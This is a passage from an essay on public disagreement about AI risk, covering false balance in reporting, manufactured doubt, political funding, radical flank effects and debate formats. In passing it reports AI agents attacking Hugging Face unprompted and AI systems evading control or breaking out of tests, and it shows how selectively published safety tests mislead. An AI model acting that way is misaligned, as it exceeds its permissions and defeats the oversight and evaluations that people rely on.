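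Critics of talk about extinction sometimes make the same connection. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that a flawed and fairly stupid AI system in control of nuclear weapons is more likely to cause mass death than a superintelligent one, and that work on present concerns would also reduce long-term risks. Yudkowsky could accept the point about nuclear weapons and still reply that no amount of work on biased software will show anyone how to control a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues give a more moderate reply to a similar argument, which holds that carelessness and greed cause most of the danger and that reducing them would be enough. They point out that someone has to study the possible catastrophes to know which kinds of carelessness matter most.

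People who consider more than one story about AI may also notice more of what could go wrong. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 45 participants described the likely benefits and harms of a health care AI system. One group did so unaided, another first read short AI-written stories in which such systems helped or hurt people, and a third discussed the stories with simulated experts before writing.

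The researchers sorted the harms people named into 17 types and measured how evenly the answers were spread, using Shannon entropy. If a fraction pᵢ of the answers falls into type i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The variety score is zero when everyone names the same type of harm and about 4.09 when all 17 types are equally common. The unaided group scored 2.33, the group that read stories 2.93, and the group that also discussed them 3.70. Raising 2 to the power of each score gives the number of equally common types that would produce that score, which is 5 for the unaided group, 7.6 for the second and 13 for the third. In the unaided group, 79% of the answers concerned health and well-being, loss of a service, or privacy. Only the group that discussed the stories mentioned cultural harms or harms to political life. Its members also named a wider range of benefits, so thinking about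 more harms had not stopped them from thinking about benefits.

Entropy measures the breadth of answers, not their accuracy. A group that imagined 13 unlikely harms would score higher than one that correctly identified the three that matter. Entropy also rises when people spread the same number of answers more evenly across categories, which someone worried about distraction might see as less attention to privacy. Most participants had technical backgrounds, and the two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately. Still, people cannot prepare for a harm they have never thought of, and the experiment suggests that people working alone overlook many.

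### Measures that different camps can share

Outside audits are the clearest example of a measure that serves several concerns. An article in Time notes that auditors have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and argues that they could also catch AI systems that evade human control or copy themselves. The two kinds of audit need different tests, but both need access to the system and people who understand it.

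Suppose it takes six days to test a system for bias, six to test it for signs that it might escape control, and four to get access and learn how it works. With 80 working days, an agency that did the two audits separately would spend 20 days on each system and could examine four. If it combined the audits, it would do the four days of setup only once per system, spend 16 days on each, and could examine five. If it tested for only one danger, it would spend 10 days on each and could examine eight. Sharing the setup reduces the competition between the two concerns but doesn't eliminate it.

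Incident reporting can serve both concerns because the same office can receive a report about a chatbot that encouraged a suicide and one about an agent that broke out of a test. Whether it does so largely depends on what the law counts as an incident. California's 2025 law for the largest developers focuses on deaths, injuries and loss of control, so it does not require a company to report that a hiring tool has been rejecting qualified women. Critics focused on present harms could reasonably support incident reporting and still feel that this law ignored their concerns.

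Whistleblower protection can more easily serve people with different concerns. In 2024 people from OpenAI complained to the American financial regulator that the company's agreements restricted staff from warning the authorities about risks. An employee who has found racial bias and one who has found a dangerous capability need the same protection from being sued or dismissed. Even a sceptic who doubts that such employees will find much has little reason to want them silenced. But a law that protects only people who report catastrophic risks would repeat the problem with California's definition of an incident.

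### Where the concerns conflict

Some choices, such as publishing a model's weights, would help with one danger and make another worse. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run, study and alter the model. Someone who fears concentrated power has good reason to want companies to publish them, because outsiders can then look for bias without asking permission, and small firms and poorer countries depend less on a few American companies. But users can also remove a published model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the model, which would worry someone who fears catastrophe. A government could allow publication of weaker models only, but the two camps would then disagree about where to set the limit.

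Secrecy causes a similar conflict. Worried researchers want companies to protect their model weights from theft and to withhold details that might help someone build a weapon. People refused a loan by an AI system want to know how it reached the decision, and researchers who study bias want to examine the training data. A company can resolve some of this conflict by separating dangerous information from information that is merely embarrassing. If a document is both, a confidential auditor could read it, but the people affected would have to trust the auditor's judgement.

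A pause in training more powerful models is the hardest case, because it might prevent a catastrophe but would do nothing for someone the police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition system already in use. A ban on facial recognition would help that person but would not address loss of control. A legislature with time for only one of these bills has to choose. It could combine them in a single law to win the supporters of both, but it would also face the opponents of both, and a later government could repeal the two measures together. Biden's executive order covered bias and fraud as well as the dangerous capabilities of the most powerful models, and when Trump revoked it in January 2025, he removed the legal basis for all of that work.

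## When a range of views misleads: false balance, paid doubt and political camps

A debate can include many views and still mislead the public. A journalist may give a fringe opinion half the space in an article, a company may pay for an opinion that suits it, or voters may take their opinion from their party. People who disagree about which AI bill to pass first, however, usually mean what they say.

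### False balance in climate reporting

False balance means presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one. The best-known example is American reporting on climate change. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, searched four leading newspapers for "global warming" and found 3,543 news articles from 1988 to 2002. They read a random sample of 636, and 340 of those dealt with whether people were contributing to the warming.

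Of those 340 articles, 179 gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation explained all of it. Another 120 mentioned both views but stressed the human contribution, which came closest to what climate scientists were reporting. Of the rest, 21 stressed the doubts and 20 mentioned only the human contribution. Coverage differed reliably from what scientists were reporting in every year from 1990 to 2002, but not in 1988 or 1989. Boykoff and Boykoff blame the journalistic habit of quoting someone on each side. Reporters do this because they seldom have the time or knowledge to check a scientific claim.

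Inkstain's blog post *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that the newspapers had a problem but objects that Boykoff and Boykoff also counted articles as biased if they balanced calls for immediate, mandatory action against calls for caution. Scientists can establish that people are warming the planet, but what to do about it is a separate question, and a newspaper may have good reason to report several answers.

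Newspapers later covered climate change more accurately. Lucy McAllister and colleagues (2021) examined coverage in five countries from 2005 to 2019 and found that about nine in ten articles accurately represented the human contribution to warming.

### Koehler's experiments

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, found that readers only partly correct for a misleading pair of quotations when told how many experts hold each view. In one experiment, 393 Americans each read a statement about economics and the true percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed with it, disagreed or were uncertain.

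| Statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times makes consumers better off | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why typical American wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

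Some participants also read a comment from one economist who agreed and one who disagreed, and they knew that Koehler had picked one from each side. For the first two statements, these participants thought there was less agreement among the economists than participants who saw only the percentages did. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. For the last two statements, where the economists were divided, the comments made little difference.

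Koehler found a similar but modest effect in three experiments with film reviews. In the first, people who saw only the count of good and bad reviews estimated the best films' score at 90.0 out of 100, while people who also read the best and worst review estimated it at 88.4. The effect on people's ability to tell good films from mediocre ones was largest when Koehler asked them to rate each excerpt, which made them read it closely. He suspects that a video of two experts arguing would distort people's impressions more than a written sentence or two.

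He did not test scientific topics, and he can only suggest why the effect occurs. People may not account for how the comments were chosen. They may take two opposing comments as a sign of an even split, or the conflict itself may make them feel unsure. If the pairing causes the effect, journalists could quote experts in proportion to how many hold each view. Stating the consensus also helps, even if it does not fully solve the problem. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes an experiment in which a statement of the expert consensus reduced the weight that readers gave to people who deny climate change.

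### Whether debates about AI are falsely balanced

Experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, so a debate between a worried expert and an unworried one is more like a debate about the minimum wage, which divides economists, than one about the carbon tax, on which most of them agree. Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and found that between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Koehler's evidence suggests that hearing one expert from each side would not much distort the public's idea of such a split.

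The charge of false balance is stronger on narrower questions. In the same survey, 86% of the researchers thought AI's power to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. If a programme invited one expert who worried about deepfakes and one who did not, viewers would misjudge expert opinion, as newspaper readers did on climate change.

A debate about extinction can also mislead by pairing two unusual positions. If Yudkowsky and Andreessen shared a stage with equal time, viewers would hear nothing from the many researchers who put the risk of extinction between 1% and 50%. A producer could add a third guest from the middle or, more cheaply, show the spread of estimates from a large survey.

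Anyone who wants to report the true split also has to decide whom to count. Climate reporters could turn to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises a mature science. The nearest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs with the backing of some thirty governments. It reports that experts disagree about loss of control. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, but a survey of economists or military historians might give a different split, and nobody has established whose opinion on extinction is worth most. Inkstain's objection applies here too, since experts who agreed about the risk could still disagree about a pause.

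Some critics complain of too little balance. After Jacob Coxon's resignation, his Anthropic colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years above 10%. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this was "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." An essay in the British magazine Prospect cites the exchange as an example of how readily journalists believe people who have built AI. In the same essay, Bender complains that journalists ignore other experts or put them in a "sceptics box". Her complaint is fair, but Hinton's opinion is not unusual among AI researchers, so harder questions would have improved the interview more than an opposing guest.

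### How tobacco companies manufactured doubt

Unlike the climate reporters, the tobacco companies set out to mislead people, as Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). In December 1953, after new studies had linked smoking to cancer, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met and turned to a public relations firm. The following month they published a statement in some 400 newspapers that questioned the evidence and promised to fund research. An executive at one company wrote in 1969, "Doubt is our product." The companies did not need to prove that cigarettes were safe, because as long as the public thought scientists were still arguing, smokers had a reason to keep smoking and legislators had a reason to wait.

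Some of the scientists the tobacco companies paid were distinguished and did good work, for example on other causes of disease. The physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, helped one tobacco company distribute about $45 million for research. He also co-founded a think tank, the Marshall Institute, that later promoted doubts about global warming. Journalists unintentionally helped the campaign because they could always find a second opinion when they wanted one.

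A company can mislead people in this way without publishing a single false result. Take an invented case in which a safe AI system passes a certain kind of safety test 95% of the time and a dangerous one passes 70% of the time. You think the system is as likely to be safe as dangerous. If the company runs one test and reports a pass, your probability that the system is safe should rise to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) = 0.58.

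Now suppose the company runs five such tests and publishes only one that the system passed. A dangerous system will pass at least one of the five with probability 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%, so the published pass is almost no evidence that the system is safe, and your probability should stay at about 50%. The result is genuine, but anyone who does not know about the other four tests will be too confident in the system's safety.

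James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner studied this tactic in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020). They took a model like Zollman's, in which scientists share evidence about two options, and added a propagandist who shares only the results that favour the worse option. Policymakers who hear from both can end up believing the propagandist while the scientists reach the right answer. The tactic works best when the evidence comes from many small studies, because small studies are more likely to mislead by chance.

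### Biddle and Leuschner's conditions

Motives do not work well as a test for separating harmful dissent, such as the tobacco campaign, from the useful kind that Mill and Longino defended. In 2007, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, offered scientists $10,000 for work critical of the IPCC's latest report. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, ask what was wrong with this offer. Wanting a particular result cannot be the fault, because scientists often set out to confirm what they expect. Wanting money or fame cannot be the fault either, since Kitcher showed that such motives can spread researchers usefully across rival ideas. Someone who cares only about money, not truth, probably harms inquiry, but outsiders can seldom prove that money is a person's only motive.

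They propose a test based on inductive risk, which is the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Dissent from a claim damages inquiry, they argue, if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Rejecting the claim would probably do severe harm if the claim is true.
2. The dissenting research breaks an established standard of the field.
3. The research protects producers from the cost of a mistake by exposing the public to more risk.
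4. The producers and the public are largely different people.

Research on bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics, illustrates the second and third conditions. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses linked it to harmful effects, and none of the industry-funded studies did. The chemical acts like the hormone oestrogen, but some industry researchers used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen. Using this strain reduced the risk of a false alarm, which would have hurt the manufacturers, but increased the risk of missing a real danger to the public. It also broke a toxicology rule that researchers should choose animals that respond to the kind of substance they are testing.

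Dissent of this kind can hinder research as well as add a bad study to the literature. Two critics attacked a famous graph of rising temperatures by the climate scientist Michael Mann and his colleagues. According to Biddle and Leuschner, other specialists quickly found serious errors in the criticism, but a congressman, Joe Barton, cited press coverage of it in 2005 when he demanded Mann's funding records, computer code and research history. Mann had to hire lawyers and lost research time. Attacks like this can also frighten other scientists away from a topic. An equally bad paper against Einstein's theory of relativity would not do this damage, because no powerful industry would gain from promoting it.

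### Whether such tests silence honest critics

The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann think that nobody can apply such tests reliably. They first point to dissent that is clearly harmful but doesn't meet Biddle and Leuschner's conditions. According to Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, they note that people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who call childhood vaccines unsafe, are working against the interests of drug companies. Even doubt about climate change hurts companies that sell alternative energy while it helps other producers. Biddle and Leuschner can reply that they never claimed to cover every case, but a test that misses such clear cases is less useful.

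The second condition causes more trouble, because both sides in a scientific dispute often accept the same standard and disagree about who has broken it. Mann's critics discarded a pattern in the data that they considered noise, and Mann considered it the main finding. Specialists could settle that dispute, but a journalist or a legislator would have had to rely on someone else's judgment.

Excluding scientists who have a financial stake would also exclude the wrong people. Furman's review of de Melo-Martín and Intemann's 2018 book, *The Fight against Doubt*, gives two of their examples. Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccines, has had a financial interest in them, and Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the IPCC, had investments in alternative energy. In an earlier paper, *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann call targeting dissent as an obstacle to policy "misguided and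 dangerous".

De Melo-Martín and Intemann propose making science more trustworthy. Thabo Mbeki, then South Africa's president, listened to scientists who denied that HIV causes AIDS, partly because he suspected mainstream scientists of racism, and about 330,000 people died needlessly. De Melo-Martín and Intemann argue that the deniers would have had little influence if he had trusted the mainstream scientists. But trust takes years to build, and an industry can undermine it in the meantime.

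Miller tries to repair the test by changing its conditions. He would discount dissent if an illegitimate political process produced it, if acting on it would distribute the risks unfairly, or if its standard of evidence falls outside any workable range. His example of the last is an industry researcher who found that nearly all the ladybirds that ate a genetically modified corn had died after eight days. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and called the corn safe. Nash's *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science* adds that leaving harmful dissent alone can also be dangerous, so acting against it is sometimes right.

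The dispute is smaller if acting against dissent means exposing who produced it. Leuschner defends only this kind of action in *Is it appropriate to 'target' inappropriate dissent?*, and accepts that people may wrongly disqualify honest critics. A rule that researchers must disclose their funding and register tests before running them would have exposed both the ladybird experiment and the company that publishes one test in five. It would not require any official to decide which critics are honest.

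### Reassurance that pays

Many people profit when the public thinks AI is safe. Andreessen invests in AI companies, and Huang sells them chips. Amodei has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, which Huang called nonsense, according to Euronews. If we treat "AI could cause a catastrophe" as the claim and reassurance as the dissent, Biddle and Leuschner's first condition is clearly met, since wrongly rejecting the claim could mean extinction. The third condition fits research that spares companies from needless rules but exposes everyone else to more danger.

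The fourth condition fits AI less well than it fit tobacco. Cigarette makers could avoid the harm by not smoking, but human extinction would kill AI investors too, and a needless delay in AI development would hurt patients as well as shareholders. Still, the companies would collect most of the profit from going ahead, while everyone would bear the risk.

Most of the people who offer reassurance do not meet the second condition. No field has an established standard for estimating the chance that future machines will kill everyone, so LeCun and Pinker have not broken one, and there is no consensus for them to dissent from. The test gives no reason to treat them like the tobacco industry's scientists, and neither does the fact that rich people like their conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is no better or worse because companies have quoted it.

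The test is more useful for specific claims about specific systems. A developer could repeat the trick with the insensitive rats by testing a model for dangerous skills without the software tools that its users will have. The model would look safer, but most evaluators would recognise the method as poor. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* argues that harmful dissent depends above all on skewed science and effective publicity. Large AI companies are well placed to produce both, because they run many of the tests and the press reports their announcements.

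### Danger as advertising

Critics also accuse AI companies of profiting from fear. A company that says its product might end the world implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) argues that talk of extinction helps technology companies shape regulation, makes their jobs sound important to recruits, and encourages investment. News outlets benefit too, since frightening stories attract readers. Many people also think pessimists are more intelligent than optimists. Academics and campaigners who sincerely fear extinction may therefore promote the companies without intending to.

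Critics also accuse the leading companies of wanting rules that their rivals cannot afford to follow. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI research group Google Brain, said in 2023 that large companies were exaggerating the danger of extinction to get regulation that would hurt open-source competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

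Miller's condition about fairness suits this accusation better than Biddle and Leuschner's test, which was designed for the usual case, where a warning protects the public at the producers' expense. If a licence cost every developer $50 million, a company with billions in revenue could easily afford it, but a start-up would close, and the public would face higher prices from fewer companies.

The companies' actions give this theory mixed support. Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, as the theory predicts. But OpenAI opposed California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risks, although the bill was aimed at the largest models. Anthropic supported the state's narrower 2025 law, but a company that wanted to crush small rivals would have chosen a different one, because this law places its main duties on the largest developers, including Anthropic, and leaves start-ups alone.

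The advertising theory is harder to test, because sincere and cynical warnings may be worded the same way. One useful sign is whether the company gives anything up. A company gives up little by calling its model dangerous, and may attract customers by doing so. OpenAI lost revenue when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which looks less like advertising, although the company could hope to gain a reputation for care. The theory also does little to explain warnings from people with nothing to sell. Yudkowsky wants these companies to stop, and Hinton left Google before he began his warnings.

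### Who pays for each side

The dispute over AI has reached American elections through political committees that can raise unlimited sums. The largest committee favoring light regulation, Leading the Future, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include Andreessen's investment firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. In November 2025 it chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target. The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta had committed $65 million to state elections.

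On the other side, Anthropic announced the same month that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The group hoped to raise $50 million to $75 million in all. By these figures, which date from before the main campaign for the November 2026 elections, the committees against strict rules began with several times as much money.

Among charities and research groups, the worried side is much better funded than that comparison suggests. Coefficient Giving has committed large sums to work on advanced AI, and in 2021 Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Unlike the tobacco companies, which profited from doubt, donors like these do not profit directly from alarm. But researchers who depend on them may find it easier to get a grant for showing that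 a danger is real than for showing that it is not.

AI companies pay for both messages. Brockman's donation supports a committee that opposes strict rules, while his company has called for mandatory national rules. For voters, the laws a company pays to pass or defeat are better evidence of what it thinks than its statements about danger.

### Whether extreme positions help moderate ones

Even when everyone is sincere, an extreme speaker can change how people see a moderate one, which sociologists call a radical flank effect. Some people who worry about AI hope that Yudkowsky's demand for a worldwide ban makes Bengio's proposals seem reasonable by comparison. Others fear that Yudkowsky makes them all look unreasonable.

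Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested whether a radical group changes how people see a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of a second group that was either moderate or radical. When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, people thought the moderate group was less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. A radical agenda pursued by ordinary means had no such effect.

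Marcus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found something similar outside the laboratory when they surveyed Britons before and after the campaign group Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway around London in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group.

These findings are weak support for the hope about Yudkowsky. His agenda is radical, but he pursues it through books, interviews and appeals for a treaty, and in the experiments a radical agenda alone did not help the moderates. The findings don't justify radical tactics either, since Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in 2020 that extreme protests reduce support for the protesters' own movement. Neither set of experiments measured what happens when someone gets hurt, as could have happened in the attack on Altman's home.

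Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on opinions about AI, though it would be simple to do. One group would read only Bengio's case for regulation, another would read it after Yudkowsky's case for a ban, and a third would read it after Andreessen's case for speed. Any benefit to moderates might be smaller in AI than in other movements, because opponents call people with very different estimates of the risk "doomers", which makes the contrast between them harder to see.

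### Marcus's argument that warnings sped up the race

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, thinks the loudest warnings about AI helped to cause what they were meant to prevent. He also wants society to work much harder on AI safety, and thinks even ten or twenty years would be a short time to prepare. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, published in early 2026, he argued that people who said artificial general intelligence was close had given its developers free publicity. Their claims carried extra weight because they seemed independent of the companies. Investors then made the companies rich, he wrote, and governments came to see language models as vital to national survival.

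Marcus's main example is a dispute between Anthropic and Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary. Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human control. Hegseth then turned to OpenAI, which signed a contract that Marcus considers weak. Marcus suspects that Hegseth was so aggressive partly because he had heard for years how powerful the technology was. He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that doomers planned for uncontrollable machines but not for impulsive politicians. Marcus fears that armies will use unreliable AI in war, and that people will ignore warnings when a truly dangerous system arrives.

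The history of the companies supports part of this. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up artificial general intelligence, because he had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get early funding, and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky has called OpenAI's launch a disaster for humanity's chances of survival. But the events they describe took place by 2015. They show that the idea of superintelligence inspired people to try to build it, but not that later warnings sped them up.

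Marcus offers no evidence that separates the effect of warnings from other causes of the race. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, as Swoboda and colleagues argued about investment. Investors had also heard optimists promise enormous profits, a more direct reason to invest than a threat of extinction. A defence secretary would probably want software that can analyse intelligence or write code even if nobody had called it dangerous. Anthropic's refusal also counts against Marcus, because the company that refused was the one whose founders worried most about AI.

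Marcus's argument depends heavily on his view that the technology is overrated. He quotes his own essay from summer 2025, in which he was hard-pressed to find any field where language models act without human help. A year later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. The episode fits his complaint that the systems are unreliable, but people who had warned about autonomous AI were not simply repeating hype. If they were right about the danger, staying silent would have had drawbacks too. His argument would then be a reason to warn more carefully, for instance by leaving out claims about which country will win, rather than a reason to stop warning.

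### Whether AI risk divides voters by party

Once an issue becomes part of a party's identity, people tend to judge a claim by who makes it. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* warns that destructive conflict becomes more likely when people sort themselves into exclusive camps. When opinions cut across other loyalties, any majority is likely to include members of each minority, so the majority has less reason to mistreat those minorities.

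American voters were not divided by party over AI in 2025. In the Pew survey of that June, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In earlier surveys, Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats. In the Gallup survey that found wide support for safety rules, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans favoured them. The questions were about AI in general, so the parties could differ more over the risk of extinction.

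Politicians have not divided neatly by party either. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill to make developers submit advanced systems to federal testing. The joint appearance by Bannon and Sanders a year later also brought right and left together. Some of the sharpest disagreements are within the parties. Trump has opposed strict rules that Bannon and Hawley want, and Newsom vetoed a bill that his fellow Democrats had passed.

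Trust in government to regulate AI already differs by party. In Pew's 2025 survey, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively. A Republican was president, so the gap may reflect views of him more than views of AI. Still, it suggests that a future regulator could lose the confidence of half the country after an election.

Climate change shows how quickly agreement between the parties can disappear. In the late 1990s, similar shares of Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that global warming had already begun. By 2008 the parties were more than thirty points apart. One difference with AI is that the main political committees support candidates from both parties. Leading the Future and Public First Action each work through separate Republican and Democratic groups, so neither has an obvious interest in making AI risk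 the cause of one party.

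## Ways of arranging disagreement and what each has achieved

AI risk is not yet a partisan issue in the United States, so people can still argue about it without opposing their own party. How much anyone learns from the argument depends partly on its format. Two experts who disagree could debate on stage for an hour or work on a joint study for eight weeks, and these formats reward very different behaviour.

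| Format | What goes in | What participants do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage debate | Two sides, a motion and an audience | Try to win votes in an hour or two | Votes before and after |
| Open letters | Two authors and their readers | Answer each other's arguments at length | A record of claims and concessions |
| Adversarial collaboration | People who disagree, with time and paid support | Look for questions whose answers would move them | Forecasts and a list of cruxes |
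| Argument mapping | Recordings of people who may never have met | Nothing more, since analysts compare what they said | A map of where the arguments part |
| Joint statement | Authors from opposing sides | Negotiate wording they can all sign | A list of shared claims |
| Citizens' panel | Members of the public, expert witnesses and a question | Question the witnesses, then deliberate | Recommendations, and sometimes a law |

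### Stage debates and what their votes measure

At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, the share of the audience that agreed that AI research and development poses an existential threat fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards. The side that gains votes wins, so LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, beat Bengio and Tegmark, although nearly two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them.

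These totals don't show how many people changed their minds. They would be the same if 3% of the audience had switched from yes to no and nobody else had changed sides, or if 23% had switched from yes to no and 20% from no to yes. The motion also didn't specify a probability, so two people who both put the risk at 2% could vote on opposite sides, and someone whose estimate fell from 50% to 5% could vote yes both times.

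*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares individual attendees' survey answers from before and after a Harvard book event in March 2026. Soares presented the case for expecting extinction from AI for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. In each, they estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies continued developing it largely unimpeded.

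The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the people who knew least changed their estimates the most. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
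| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Familiarity had made no significant difference to people's estimates before the event, so the event caused the groups' estimates to diverge. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts could better appreciate some of Kestin's objections, such as the idea that language models may understand human values because they learn from human writing. But only two experts changed their answers, and the others may already have heard Soares's arguments.

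The newcomers also became more confident, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, after about an hour. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity. It could equally be a warning, because nobody on stage both believed the opposite case and argued for it, which is what Mill thought people needed to hear. The study had no comparison group, the speaker was one of the paper's two authors, and people had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their starting median was about 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. A better experiment would send half the newcomers to hear LeCun. If their estimates fell as far as the others' rose, the most likely explanation would be that newcomers follow whoever is speaking.

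### The letters between Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI with money at stake. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker refused in an open letter in the magazine Quillette. *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that he dismissed such debates as contests staged for spectators.

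Alexander replied with a letter agreeing that in-person debates are "confrontational and bad for truth-seeking". He had wanted one anyway because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable and would have enjoyed reading it back to Pinker on stage. Alexander says that podcasters and debating societies sent him a great many offers to host the debate.

Pinker made the larger concessions. IT之家 reports that he admitted he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He takes bioterrorism, cyber-attacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful engineering with independent oversight. Alexander granted that today's systems are better than people at some things and worse at others, and that progress will level off eventually, but he sees no reason to expect this to happen below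 human ability.

Letters let Alexander go through Pinker's record, which would have been hard to do fairly on a stage. Pinker had argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit from animals to people to machines, because any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander answered that the same reasoning would prove that nothing is bigger than a person, since objects can be large in one dimension and small in another. He cited research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' test scores. He also revisited doubts Pinker had expressed in 2019, 2022 and 2023 about whether language models would keep improving, and pointed out that later models had overcome the failures under discussion. Readers can look all of this up. It is a strong reply about capabilities, but it does not answer Pinker's separate argument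 about dominance.

On 23 November, Pinker (2026) answered with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an essay that takes nearly an hour to read. He opens with the killings in *AI 2027* and remarks that its authors had considered 2027, then six weeks away, the most likely year. This is unfair to them, because the passage he quotes puts the killings in mid-2030, and 2027 was their most likely year for the arrival of extremely capable AI. Readers can check this too, which is an advantage of the format even when the writers are at their most combative.

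Neither man seems to have changed his view on the main question. Pinker's concessions came in his first letter, before Alexander had answered him, so the progress of AI probably prompted them. An open letter doesn't oblige its author to state what would change their mind, and a public concession is embarrassing when the other side has made the dispute about honour. Conceding a point may be easier in private letters. The commentator Richard Hanania published an email exchange with Pinker and wrote, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, that such conversations had shifted his views "quite a bit". But Hanania had already published an article sceptical of the usual fears, so Pinker did not have to move him far.

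### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get people to state what would change their minds. After its 2022 tournament left experts and superforecasters far apart, it ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. In this kind of study, people who disagree work together to find or test what divides them. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, in 2024 and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

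Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two experts on AI or related subjects. The other eleven were worried experts, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded the project. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world's population stayed below a million or its yearly output stayed below a trillion dollars.

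The worried group's median probability for such a catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussions contributed little even to this small convergence. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4, a development outside the project.

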